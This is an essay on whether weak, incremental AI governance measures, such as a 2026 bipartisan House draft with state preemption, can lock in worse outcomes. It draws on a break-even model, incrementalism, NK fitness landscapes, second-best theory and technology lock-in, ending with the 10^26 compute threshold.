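# When incremental improvements in AI governance block better outcomes

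## What the worry is and how to state it

AI governance consists of the laws, public agencies, company policies and international agreements used to limit the harm artificial intelligence can do. It mostly changes in small steps. A state adds a reporting duty, or a company publishes its plans for testing a new model, and the risk falls a little. Some people who want much stronger rules worry that such a step can also do harm, because it may make those rules harder to get later.

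A member of the US Congress might think that no company should train the most capable AI models without a government licence, but find that only a weaker bill has the votes. Congress came close to this choice in June 2026, when six members of the House of Representatives, three from each party, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would make developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue publish a safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities trigger which protective measures. They would also have to hire a licensed outside auditor to check their compliance twice a year, and would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for a violation. But for three years the draft would also preempt, or override, state laws that specifically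 regulate the development of AI models.

Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that the draft turned the current floor on state AI law into a federal ceiling. The industry group NetChoice liked the effort in general but called the auditing rules aggressive, so whether the draft counts as weak depends a good deal on who is judging it. In July the sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Carson's group responded with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, which welcomed the improvements but objected that the bill would still preempt state safeguards. The member who wants a licence has to decide whether to vote for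 this bill.

### The terms

A bill like this is an *incremental step*, a policy change that somewhat improves present arrangements but leaves most of them in place. Voting it down and campaigning only for the licence would be a *discontinuous strategy*, an attempt to move directly to a very different arrangement, such as a ban or a binding treaty.

Policy can get stuck after an incremental step. At a *local optimum*, no available small change improves the arrangement, but a larger change would. A country with twice-yearly audits might find that a third audit adds cost and catches nothing new, while a licensing agency would do far better but needs a statute, a budget and expert staff all at once. Under *lock-in*, an arrangement persists because it is too expensive to leave, even when people know of a better one. In the audit example, the auditors and companies have built their work around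 the old system, so changing it would be expensive for all of them.

*Path dependence* is the wider term, and it means that later outcomes depend on the order and timing of earlier choices. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, applied the idea to AI agencies before most of them existed. Stix argued that new institutions are difficult to change once they are running, and that governments facing unexpected change often use the institutions and legal texts they already have because that is quicker than developing new ones. Early institutions will therefore "constrain" or "catalyse" later governance. Both effects are path dependence, but only the constraining kind is a reason to hesitate over a useful bill.

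### When a step does net harm

Anyone can say of any modest law that it will get in the way of a better one. To be testable, the worry needs a form that evidence could count against. Let b be the benefit that the step brings by itself. Let G be the benefit of the better regime, measured from present arrangements, p0 the chance of reaching that regime without the step, and p1 the chance of reaching it with the step. Without the step the expected benefit is p0 × G. With the step it is b + p1 × G. The step does net harm only if the first total is larger, that is, only if

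b < (p0 − p1)G.

If the better regime is worth 100 and the step is worth 2, the step does net harm when it lowers the chance of the better regime by more than two percentage points. Suppose the chance would be 20 percent without the step. If the step cuts it to 15 percent, the expected loss is 5 and the direct gain is 2, for a net loss of 3. At 18 percent, the step breaks even. Any rise in the chance adds to the step's value, so a step that lifts it to 25 percent is worth 7 in total, 5 of which comes from the higher chance of the better regime.

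The break-even point depends on the ratio of b to G, so two people who agree about the politics can still disagree about the bill. Someone who values the better regime at only 10 would need to expect a fall of more than 20 points before turning down a step worth 2. The fall also cannot be larger than p0. A legislator who values the licence at 100 but gives it a one percent chance even without the weaker bill has no reason, on these numbers, to refuse that bill, since losing the chance entirely would reduce the expected value by 1, while the bill adds 2. The worry is therefore strongest for people who think the better regime is both very valuable and within reach.

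The probabilities in the inequality need a date, because a step may delay the better regime without preventing it. The benefit b has to be net of whatever the step removes. For example, a federal law that displaces good state laws brings less benefit than its text suggests, and b could even start below zero. The sum also counts b in full when the better regime later replaces the step, which slightly overstates the step's value. A harder problem is that nobody can measure a two-point change in the chance of a one-off political event. Evidence can show that a mechanism exists and which way it usually pushes, but how much it pushes in a particular case is a matter of judgement.

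### Too small, a waste of effort, or in the way

Critics of a weak bill tend to conflate three complaints: that it does too little, that it takes effort away from something better, and that it blocks something better.

The complaint about size is that b is small compared with the danger, or with G. But a law that is far too small for the problem is still worth having if it leaves p1 equal to p0. The complaint about effort is that the advocates could use their time better. If the same months of work could raise the chance of the better regime from p0 to some higher figure p2, the advocates should spend them there whenever (p2 − p0)G is greater than b + (p1 − p0)G. That can be true even when the step does good now and helps later. The complaint about blocking is that the step itself makes p1 lower than p0. Of the three, only this complaint could make the inequality true of a step with real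 benefits.

One way to tell the complaints apart is to imagine that the weak law passes overnight without anyone having to work for it. People who thought it too small will be indifferent, and those who objected to the effort will be pleased to get the gain without it. Only those who believe the law blocks something better will be sorry. The member of Congress is in nearly this position, since voting takes almost no time, so neither smallness nor wasted effort is a reason to vote no.

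### The case for small steps

Anyone who refuses a useful step on these grounds is arguing against a strong default in favor of taking it. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, the political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959) compared two ways of making policy. In the "root" method, an official first settles the goals, then surveys the options and picks the best. In the "branch" method, the official compares a few policies that differ a little from the present one. The official chooses goals and analyzes options together, according to the University of Utah's teaching summary *"Muddling Through"?*.

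Lindblom preferred the branch method, and gave four reasons why a succession of small changes avoids "serious lasting mistakes". Policymakers learn from past steps what similar steps are likely to do. They need not attempt big jumps, which would require predictions beyond anyone's knowledge. With each new step, they can test the predictions they made for the last one. They can often fix an error fairly quickly. His point about prediction applies well to AI. Stix observed that even experts disagree about how the technology will develop, which makes it very hard to say now what governance it will need.

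The philosopher Karl Popper had reached a similar view through the philosophy of science, which he set out in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1944) and *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and called "piecemeal social engineering". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains it, reformers should change one institution at a time to address a concrete problem such as unemployment, watch what happens, and adjust. If they remodel many institutions together, they cannot tell which change caused which effect. Larger changes also bring more unexpected results, which eventually force the planners to improvise. Remodelling a whole society also takes concentrated power, and people who hold such power are usually hostile to criticism, so the planners lose the critics who would have told them what was going wrong.

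It is unclear how much of this counts against a discontinuous strategy for AI. Popper objected to rebuilding the whole of society from a blueprint. Requiring a licence to train the most capable models would be drastic, but it would apply to one activity and a handful of companies, and it would aim to prevent a definite harm. Popper's argument applies to changing many things at once much more than to making any one change strict. Popper himself found it hard to distinguish piecemeal from wholesale change, and while writing the two books he counted the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal.

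Small steps also make agreement easier. Popper thought that people agree more readily on fighting misery, which they know from experience, than on promoting new kinds of happiness, which they can only theorise about. According to Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation*, a university teaching page, Lindblom's method also produces policies that respond to the goals of a sufficiently broad set of constituents. A bill with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors has at least some of that breadth.

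In *Incrementalism*, Bendor (2015) found that Lindblom's full method has almost disappeared as a coherent strategy, but its separate rules of thumb thrive in many applied fields, often combined with the optimising typical of the root method.

Lindblom openly assumed, though, that policy "is made and re-made endlessly" and that one successful step can quickly lead to another. This assumption matters to the legislator because it fails under lock-in, when a step makes the next one harder. Errors are then no longer easy to correct, however small the step was. Lindblom also accepted that the branch method neglects important alternative policies. An official who compares only policies close to the present one may never examine a much better one further off, and so may settle at a local optimum. The worry is compatible with everything Lindblom said about ignorance and error, because it concerns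 the cases in which his assumption fails.

### Dickens on weak AI rules

Michael Dickens (2026) addressed the legislator's question in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, an essay published in June 2026, four days after the House draft. He wrote as someone who wants a strong international agreement that bans superintelligent AI until developers can prove it safe.

Dickens thinks weak rules could help in several ways. Their direct effect is small. Mandatory safety tests, for example, have a slight chance of catching a catastrophic problem in time. He is more interested in the indirect effects. To enforce a ban, a government must first know who can build advanced AI, and early monitoring of developers or chips would help provide that information. Published test results and legal protection for whistleblowers would make it more likely that alarming behaviour comes to light while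 governments can still react. Passing a first law might also make politicians more willing to pass a second.

It might also make them less willing, because once some rules exist, people ask why anyone needs more. Dickens calls this "regulation fatigue." He separates the complaint that incremental rules block better ones from the complaint that they use up advocates' time. He points out that supporting an incremental bill often takes almost no time away from stronger ones. Public support for California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, took none because no stronger bill was competing with them.

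Dickens briefly searched the literature on whether weak rules lead to strong ones and found it inconclusive. Some weak regulations preceded strong ones and others did not, and when they did, a shift in public attitudes could have caused both. The most rigorous relevant work he found was a 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues of the foot-in-the-door effect, the idea that people who grant a small request are then more likely to grant a large one. Its results were mixed and sometimes showed the opposite effect. This is weak evidence for any claim about legislatures, and later experiments on public support for policies are more directly relevant.

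Dickens concludes that weak regulations are good and that strong ones are a lot better. He is happy to see weak ones pass but would put his own marginal effort into strong ones, partly because there may not be much time, though he calls the arguments for this view "far from definitive". His preference for strong regulations therefore rests on how effort is spent, and he does not claim that weak regulations block strong ones.

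The break-even condition raises some doubt about this position. If weak rules are unlikely to prevent extinction and a global ban probably would, b is tiny beside G, and lowering the chance of a ban by a fraction of a percentage point would cancel the direct benefit. Whether weak rules are good then depends almost entirely on whether p1 is above or below p0, which the literature left open. The answer may also differ from rule to rule. Dickens describes export controls on AI chips as close to a free win, since they could slow development abroad and ease the pressure to race. A reader replied under the essay that such controls poison the atmosphere for international cooperation on AI. If the reader is right, a rule that does some good now lowers the chance of the agreement Dickens most wants. Whistleblower protection has no obvious downside of that kind.

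Voluntary commitments need no legislature, but companies can decline to take part. One example is the federal reviews of new frontier models that President Trump set up by executive order days before the House draft. State laws are binding, but a federal bill would displace them, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A federal law could reach every large developer in the country, but it could also block state action. Even the stronger Senate draft that Stan (2026) described in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would override state AI laws. An international agreement of the kind Dickens wants is the furthest of these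 from present arrangements, and no country can reach it by improving only its own law.

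## How a series of improvements can stop short of the best arrangement

Lindblom's official, who compares a few policies close to the present one and picks the best, works much like a computer search method called hill climbing. The program starts at some option and scores the neighbouring options, those one small change away. It moves to the highest-scoring neighbour and repeats this until no neighbour scores higher than the current option. Every move is an improvement, so the program never ends with a worse option than it started with. But because it compares only neighbours, it stops at the first local optimum it reaches, even if it could get to a much better option by first passing through slightly worse ones.

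Such dips appear when policies interact, so that the value of one depends on which others are in force. An invented example with three AI policies is small enough to check by hand.

### Three policies and two peaks

Suppose a country is considering a disclosure law, a licensing regulator and a law that makes AI developers liable for harm. It can adopt or reject each one, which gives eight combinations.

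| Policies in force | Benefit | Best single change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Add disclosure (3) |
| Disclosure | 3 | None |
| Regulator | 1 | Add liability (4) |
| Liability | 1 | Add the regulator (4) |
| Disclosure and regulator | 2 | Add liability (8) |
| Disclosure and liability | 2 | Add the regulator (8) |
| Regulator and liability | 4 | Add disclosure (8) |
| All three | 8 | None |

A plausible story could explain these numbers. Disclosure alone is worth 3 because journalists and investors read what companies publish. Once a regulator or a court can use those documents against the companies, the companies' lawyers remove anything informative, and the total drops to 2. Even without disclosure, a regulator and a liability law work better together, because the regulator's findings give injured people evidence to take to court. With all three in force, the regulator can demand full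 reports and a company that hides something risks ruinous damages, so the reports become honest again.

A legislature that starts with the policy offering the largest gain passes disclosure and gets 3. Adding either of the other policies would then lower the total to 2, so the legislature stops. If it starts with the regulator instead, it gains only 1, but adding liability then raises the total to 4, and adding disclosure after that raises it to 8.

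The regulator's contribution shows the interaction most clearly. The regulator adds 1 if it comes first, subtracts 1 if it follows disclosure alone, adds 3 if it follows liability alone, and adds 6 if it follows both. Without interaction, it would always add the same amount, the order would not matter, and any series of improvements would end at the best arrangement.

Even a legislature that picks at random among the changes that would improve matters, rather than always taking the largest gain, ends at 3 half the time. One time in three, it gets there by starting with disclosure. One time in six, it starts with another policy, adds disclosure, and then gains by repealing the first policy.

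The trap also depends on what counts as a single change. If the legislature started with disclosure alone, one bill that added both the regulator and liability would gain 5. Two separate bills would gain the same total if the legislature accepted a loss of 1 after the first.

Passing the disclosure law may still be the best choice, even if the country then stays stuck at 3. In the break-even condition, b is 3 and G is 8, so passing the law does net harm only if it lowers the chance of the full package by more than 37.5 percentage points. If the route through the regulator had a 30 percent chance of success and nothing would pass otherwise, its expected benefit would be 2.4, less than the 3 from disclosure, so the country should pass the disclosure law.

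### How peaks multiply

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman studied the same problem with many more parts. *Towards a general theory of adaptive walks on rugged landscapes* (Kauffman and Levin, 1987) treats evolution as a walk in which each step is a single mutation that increases fitness. The walk ends when no single mutation would increase it further. Kauffman's NK model generates the landscapes for these walks. N is the number of parts, each of which is on or off, and K is the number of other parts that affect how well each part works. The three-policy example has N = 3 and K = 2.

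*NK Fitness Landscapes* (Altenberg, 1997) describes how each combination is scored. For each part, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every possible combination of settings of that part and the K parts that affect it. A combination's score is the average of the N numbers that apply, one for each part. Changing one part's setting replaces its number, and the number of every part it affects, with an unrelated one. A change that helps one part can therefore hurt several others.

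When K is zero, there is one peak, and a climb from a random start reaches it in N/2 steps on average. When K is at its maximum, the expected number of peaks is 2^N/(N + 1). For sixteen policies, that means about 3,855 peaks among 65,536 combinations, and a typical climb ends after roughly three steps. *Effect of group organization on the performance of cooperative processes* (2016) describes an intermediate landscape, with N = 16 and K = 5, that has 296 peaks, 295 of which are only local.

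Many of these peaks are poor. Chen and Tang (2025), in *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*, cite a large evolutionary experiment that found 514 local peaks, only 74 of them with high fitness. Kauffman also described a "complexity catastrophe". If every part depends on every other, the peak that a climb reaches gets worse as parts are added, until its expected score is hardly better than the average of all combinations. The outlook is much better when each part depends on only a few others (low K), because the highest peaks then share many of their settings. A country that stopped at the wrong one of these would already have most of the right policies.

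When K grows in proportion to N, a large landscape has an enormous number of combinations that score close to the best and differ from one another in about half of their settings. Chen and Tang also proved that, near the top, no series of small changes leads from one of these combinations to another without a drop in score on the way. At a given lower level, though, such a path very probably exists if K is a small enough share of N. AI law in 2026 is presumably far from the top, so the more hopeful result may apply if the policies interact weakly.

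The management scholar Daniel Levinthal applied these landscapes to organisations. *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (Levinthal, 1997) found that when there are several peaks, an organisation's initial form has a lasting effect on its later form, because the starting position influences which peak it discovers. Two organisations can follow the same rule for improving themselves and remain permanently different. This path dependence arises even without switching costs, and it suggests that a country's choice of first AI law can still matter after that law is no longer in force.

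### When one part of the best arrangement is out of reach

The three-policy country could in principle have everything it wanted, but real reformers often know that one piece will never pass. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster analyzed this case in 1956 in their theory of the second best. An optimum usually requires several conditions to hold at once. They proved that if one condition cannot be met, meeting more of the others does not necessarily make things better, and the best remaining option generally departs from the other conditions too.

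Suppose the country's courts strike down any liability law. Disclosure and a regulator, the remaining parts of the ideal package, are worth 2 together, but disclosure alone is worth 3. The country should now leave out the regulator, even though adopting both would bring it closer to the ideal package.

If liability is ruled out, disclosure alone is also no longer a trap, because nothing better is available. Two reformers who argue over whether a weak law is a trap may therefore agree about the law itself but disagree about whether the missing provision could ever pass.

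Economists have disagreed about how much the theorem matters. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* restates it for markets, saying that if an economy violates two or more conditions for efficiency, removing one violation may not help, and adding another might. It also dismisses the theory as an exercise in filling imaginary boxes. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when neither the first-best nor the second-best optimum is achievable, governments should, under quite general conditions, keep meeting the first-best conditions piecemeal.

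Lipsey objected in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (Lipsey, 2007) that general rules for piecemeal improvement often come from models that make false assumptions and include only a few of the economy's real distortions. He repeated in his reply to Ng, *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey, 2012), that the effect of any one policy change varies with its context.

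The underlying mathematics applies beyond markets, and *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends the theorem even to abstract principles about what societies should aim for. In AI policy, campaigners on both sides are tempted to judge a weak bill by how much of the ideal law it includes or leaves out. The theorem shows that this isn't enough, because someone also has to work out what the included parts would do without the missing ones.

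### Learning by trying

In practice, a legislature often has to pass a policy to find out what it does, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that it knows the value of every neighbouring policy. *Searching for Good Policies* (Callander, 2011) models this kind of search and shows that policymaking can get stuck at arbitrarily bad outcomes, even with no institutional obstacle to change.

In the model, two candidates compete in repeated elections, and everyone observes the results of the winner's policy. Policies lie along a line. Voters know the general trend along it, for example that stricter rules tend to reduce accidents, but the true relation wanders randomly around that trend. The further a new policy is from anything already tried, the less certain its result. Voters dislike both bad outcomes and uncertainty, and they care only about the current term.

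Let μ be the expected change in the outcome for each unit of policy, and σ² the variance that each unit adds. At the first election, voters keep the present policy if its outcome lies within

α = σ²/(2|μ|)

of what the median voter wants. The noisier the relation between policy and outcome, the worse the results that voters will accept as good enough.

In an earlier working paper, Callander (2008) ran simulations with μ = −1 and σ² = 4, which make α equal to 2. A voter's loss is the squared distance from the ideal plus the variance, so if the ideal outcome is 0 and the present one is 3, staying put gives a loss of 9. Moving one unit gives an expected outcome of 2 with a variance of 4, for an expected loss of 8, so the voters try it. If the result is 1.5, they stop, because an outcome within α of the ideal is good enough.

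But suppose they are unlucky and the result is 4. In their best further experiment, they would again aim for 2, which now means moving two more units, with a variance of 8 and an expected loss of 12. The old policy has a loss of only 9, so they go back to it. Since they learn nothing new from repeating a known policy, they stay there permanently.

In 10,000 simulated runs from each of ten starting points, policy got stuck after bad luck of this kind in 17 to 50 percent of cases. The average final loss was highest for societies that began somewhat outside the tolerable range, and it fell sharply as the starting outcome worsened from 5 to 10. Voters with a terrible policy keep looking for a better one, while those with a mildly bad policy tend to land just inside the tolerable range and stop, or to return to the policy they had.

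This finding supports the worry about weak AI rules better than any count of peaks, because it explains why people can stop searching for something good once things are tolerable. That does not mean anyone should wait for things to get worse, because the voters in Callander's model always survive to the next election, while a serious enough AI disaster might leave nothing to correct.

Voters in Callander's model consider every policy, near or far, and know that an ideal one exists somewhere, but they get stuck because looking for it is too risky. Callander explicitly distinguishes this from hill climbing. The voters' early experiments are often large, and small adjustments come later, once they have overshot and are searching between two policies they have tried. This counts against Lindblom's advice to take small steps throughout. It also means that voters can get stuck after a large change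 fails. If a country introduced strict AI licensing and the agency performed badly, voters might return to weak rules and refuse to try again.

The boldness also depends on voters knowing the trend. In a version of Callander's model where they are unsure how strongly policy affects outcomes, their first experiments are more cautious, and a bad result discourages them further. AI policy probably resembles this version more closely, since experts disagree about what most of the proposed rules would achieve.

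### How much anyone knows about distant arrangements

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the philosopher Gerald Gaus used the landscape picture to criticise reformers who are guided by an ideal. He argued that laws and institutions can be combined in a huge number of ways and that their features interact, so the landscape has many peaks. An improvement can therefore lead away from the ideal, and a move towards the ideal can make society less just for a while. We also understand arrangements close to our own far better than remote ones, so a reformer may have to choose between a fairly reliable gain nearby and a distant ideal that might be unreachable, or not ideal at all. Gaus considered giving up the reliable gain for the ideal a kind of tyranny.

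Gaus's point concerns G in the break-even condition. A legislator who values a licensing regime at 100 may be relying on a guess about an untested institution. If the regime is equally likely to be worth 100 or 10, its expected value is 55, and a step worth 2 does net harm only if it lowers the chance of licensing by more than about 3.6 percentage points, instead of 2. Doubt about the ideal therefore makes the weaker bill more attractive, but the doubt would have to be very large to decide the choice by itself.

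The distance to AI licensing is also debatable. Licensing would be a large change from present AI law, but governments have licensed drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants for decades and know a fair amount about how licensing goes wrong. A worldwide ban on superintelligent AI has fewer precedents, and Gaus's argument applies more strongly to it. Also, policymakers often don't face the choice that troubled Gaus, between making an improvement and moving towards the best arrangement. In the three-policy example, starting with the regulator does both.

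Gaus's answer was an open society in which people with different views explore different possibilities. Biology offers some support for this. Altenberg describes simulations by Bergman and colleagues in which dividing a population into partly separate groups helped it find fitter combinations, especially on more rugged landscapes. If three US states each began with a different one of the three policies and always took the best next step, two would reach 8 and the other could copy them. Federal preemption would remove that advantage. However, state experiments with AI law are less separate than this example suggests, because the same few companies sell the same models in every state.

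### Whether AI policy has this shape

AI policy is less orderly than the landscape in any of these models. Legislators have to rely on forecasts of the payoffs, often from people with a stake in the answer. If officials wrongly expect every next step to fail, a country can stop where no peak exists. A mistaken forecast can also move a country off a real peak. For example, a legislature at 3 that overrates the regulator and adds it falls to 2, but the next step from there leads to 6.

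The payoffs also change as AI improves. Suppose that models become so complicated that outsiders can no longer make sense of what companies publish, and the value of disclosure alone drops from 3 to 1.5. Adding a regulator still brings the total to 2, which is now an improvement, and adding liability then raises it to 8. Disclosure alone is no longer a peak, so the better arrangement can be reached without making several changes at once. A new option can have the same effect, such as a training scheme for inspectors that makes a regulator useful from its first day. Changes in payoffs or options can also create new traps.

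How well a set of rules adapts to changing circumstances depends on how tightly its parts are linked. In Levinthal's model, tightly coupled organisations failed at high rates when their environment changed, and the survivors tended to be those that had successfully reoriented. Levinthal found no such link for loosely coupled organisations, which could adapt one part at a time. By analogy, a country whose AI rules all depend on one definition of a dangerous model may need to overhaul them all when that definition goes out of date, while separate rules on whistleblowers, incident reports and chip exports could be changed one by one.

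Companies change the payoffs too. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that developers adapt to whatever categories a law sets, for instance by splitting up a system so that no part counts as high-risk. Paz gives no measurements, but the argument fits Kauffman's extension of the NK model, in which changes in each species alter the landscapes of the others. Species on very rugged landscapes tended to settle into a stable state with low average fitness, while those on smooth landscapes never settled. A regulator and an industry that keep reacting to each other might likewise settle into a poor arrangement or never reach a stable one.

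Nobody has measured N or K for AI law, and Kauffman drew his scores at random, so the counts of peaks cannot be used to estimate how common policy traps are. The models do prove that traps can arise without lobbying or stupidity, even when every decision is sincere and every step is a real improvement. To show that a particular AI law is a trap, a critic would need to name a better arrangement, explain why each available next step from the law would make things worse, and give some reason to think another route would have reached the better arrangement.

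The June House draft probably fails that test on its merits. Published safety frameworks and twice-yearly audits would give a future licensing agency written standards and trained inspectors, so a licence should be worth more after the draft than before it. The draft's danger comes more from what these models leave out. They assume that legislatures vote for whatever is best for the public and can repeal any policy without difficulty or loss.

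## How early standards and institutions become hard to replace

The usual distance between railway rails, 4 feet 8½ inches, goes back to horse-drawn coal carts. George Stephenson had worked with this gauge on a mining tramway near Newcastle, and he kept it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for many early lines. His rivals for the contract proposed 5 feet 6 inches. As Puffert explains in *Path Dependence*, engineers have usually favoured a wider gauge, but more than half of the world's railways use Stephenson's, and few engineers think a better one would repay the cost of conversion.

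Stephenson's gauge outlasted all of his equipment because new track and trains had to be compatible with those already in use, and new railway companies wanted to connect with neighbouring lines. An AI law could become locked in for similar reasons.

### Arthur's two technologies

The economist Brian Arthur showed how chance could produce this result in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People's old equipment wears out in an unpredictable order, and each person then chooses A or B and keeps it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies improve with use, so each adoption makes the chosen one more attractive to the next person.

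In Puffert's version of the numbers, a person who prefers A would get 10 from A and 8 from B if nobody had adopted either. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff. If A already has n(A) adopters and B has n(B), this person chooses B when

8 + 0.1 × n(B) > 10 + 0.1 × n(A),

which means when B leads by more than 20 adopters. From then on even the people who prefer A choose B, so B's lead only grows. A locks in the same way if it gets more than 20 ahead.

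Until one technology leads by 21 adopters, each new adopter is equally likely to choose either. By a standard result on random walks, reaching that lead takes 441 adoptions on average (21 squared). Each technology starts with an even chance of winning, but if the first ten adopters all happen to choose A, its chance rises to 74 percent. If earlier adopters did not make a technology more valuable to later ones, those ten choices would hardly matter in the long run, and each technology would end up with about half of the users.

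The lead needed for lock-in is the difference in taste divided by the gain per adopter. If each adopter added 0.4 instead of 0.1, a lead of more than 5 would be enough. Lock-in therefore comes sooner when matching other people matters more relative to the merits of the options.

Reversing an accidental lead also gets more expensive with time. When A leads by 21, a subsidy of 0.2 is enough to bring back the people who naturally prefer B, but when A leads by 60, the subsidy must exceed 4. An earlier version of the model, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), concluded that small subsidies cannot revive an excluded technology, while large ones may drive out the dominant one.

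Nobody in this version is clearly worse off, because A and B are equally good. In another version, everyone has the same tastes. A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. The first person sensibly takes A, which makes A still better for the second person, and nobody ever tries B. After 90 adoptions, the next user gets 19 from A, but would have got 31 from B if the first 90 had chosen it.

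These results depend on the strict assumptions that people cannot wait to see what others do and that no company owns or promotes either technology. If the gains from adoption eventually level off, both technologies may survive.

### The keyboard dispute

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to a typewriter that Christopher Sholes developed in the 1860s and 1870s. Its metal typebars jammed when struck in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce the jams. Other designs soon avoided the problem, and at the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. But when touch typing appeared late in that decade, it was taught on QWERTY from the start. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and learners chose the keyboard that offices had. By the mid-1890s, manufacturers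 of other keyboards were switching to QWERTY because changing the keys was cheaper than retraining typists.

David also repeated a claim that in the 1940s the US Navy found the keyboard August Dvorak patented in 1932 to be much better than QWERTY. Typists who retrained on it reportedly recovered the cost within ten days of full-time work. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. The experiments behind the dramatic claims were dubious, and the ergonomic studies they cited gave Dvorak an advantage of 2 to 6 percent at most. Puffert reports an estimate less favourable to QWERTY from the ergonomist Donald Norman, who puts it about 10 percent behind but accepts that switching would cost more than it gained. Puffert also notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's account of how typing instruction helped QWERTY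 win. David was probably right that history mattered, but the example doesn't show a costly mistake that anyone could have corrected.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis turned this objection into a general test with three degrees of path dependence:

- First-degree: an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Someone may part their hair on the left for life because of a whim, and be perfectly happy with it.
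- Second-degree: people come to regret the choice, but they could not have known better when they made it.
- Third-degree: people knew of a better alternative and had a feasible way to reach it, but did not take it.

They count only third-degree path dependence as a failure, and they think it is rare in markets. In Arthur's second example, a company that owned B could sell it below cost to the first users and make the money back later. If everyone knew the payoffs and expected plenty of users, they might choose B on their own. A bad outcome requires that someone knows B is better but cannot profit from knowing it.

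Britain's coal wagons come closer to meeting the test. Mine owners kept small, antiquated wagons in service well into the twentieth century, although the historian Peter Scott, cited by Puffert, estimated that modern ones would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent. The railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. Rules that had once sensibly protected the mine owners from the railways also required the railways to carry the old wagons at set rates or compensate the owners. The wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised both industries following the Second World War. Scott did not work out whether changing the rules earlier would have been worth the political difficulty, so even this example may not count as third-degree. Still, a useful regulation became an obstacle to a better system, and a discontinuous change removed it.

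### Why politics may be stickier than markets

Liebowitz and Margolis based their doubts about lock-in on private markets, and they acknowledged that economists know less about it elsewhere (Margolis and Liebowitz 1998). Pierson (2000) argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that lock-in should be more common and harder to undo in politics than in markets.

He began with four sources of increasing returns that Arthur had identified in technology. All of them would apply to an AI regulator. Its set-up costs would be large, because it must recruit staff and write rules before it inspects anything, and a rival scheme would have to pay those costs again. Inspectors and companies would learn its procedures and get better at them with use. Coordination would make its rules more valuable as other governments adopted them. Finally, expectations can be self-fulfilling.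 Companies that expect the regulator to last spend money on complying with its rules, which gives them a reason to want it to last.

Pierson added a reason institutions become hard to replace that doesn't apply to ordinary technologies. People who gain authority can use it to change the rules in their own favour, so a small advantage grows. For instance, an audit law could create a profession of licensed auditors whose income depends on audits, and legislators would naturally seek their advice before replacing the audits.

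The remedies that Liebowitz and Margolis relied on are weak in politics. Nobody can patent a better law, sell it cheaply at first and recover the loss later. An agency that performs badly rarely faces a competitor that can take its customers. The effects of a policy are hard to identify, so people learn slowly from mistakes. Politicians also tend to focus on results that arrive before the next election, and most political institutions have decision rules that favour existing policy.

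Pierson explains persuasively why lock-in could happen, but his evidence for how often it happens is thinner. He cites Theda Skocpol's work on 58 American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1 percent of the population, or half that share if they admitted only one sex. Of these, 26 were still above the threshold, which Pierson takes as a sign of striking continuity. But 32 had fallen below it, and some of the survivors may have kept giving their members what they wanted. To demonstrate lock-in, someone would have to show both that an institution has lasted and that its members or its country would prefer something else but cannot get it without undue difficulty.

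### The 10^26 threshold

AI law already has a threshold with a history a little like that of the railway gauge. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This quantity, called training compute, was an attractive trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and because more compute had generally meant a more capable model.

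President Trump rescinded the order on his first day in office in 2025 (Center Forward, 2026), but state laws still use its number. California legislators had put it in a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and they used it again in SB 53, which became law in 2025. New York's RAISE Act uses it too. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the House draft of June 2026 includes the same revenue figure.

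Familiarity probably explains much of this. No known danger begins at 10^26, and the European Union chose a threshold ten times lower, 10^25, for the general-purpose models it presumes to carry systemic risk. Still, lawmakers had sensible reasons to copy the American number. It spared small developers, which made the bills easier to pass, and a company that had already checked its models against one law could reuse the work for the next. In Arthur's terms, governments gained much more from matching each other than from choosing a slightly better round number, so whichever number took an early lead was likely to become the standard.

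The 10^26 threshold fits today's AI less well than it fit the AI of 2023. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability each year, a model that would have needed 10^26 operations in late 2023 would need about 1.25 × 10^25 three years later, well below the threshold. A real case came sooner, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), with 37 billion parameters active for each. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. The reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 a month later came close to OpenAI's best released model in mathematics and coding.

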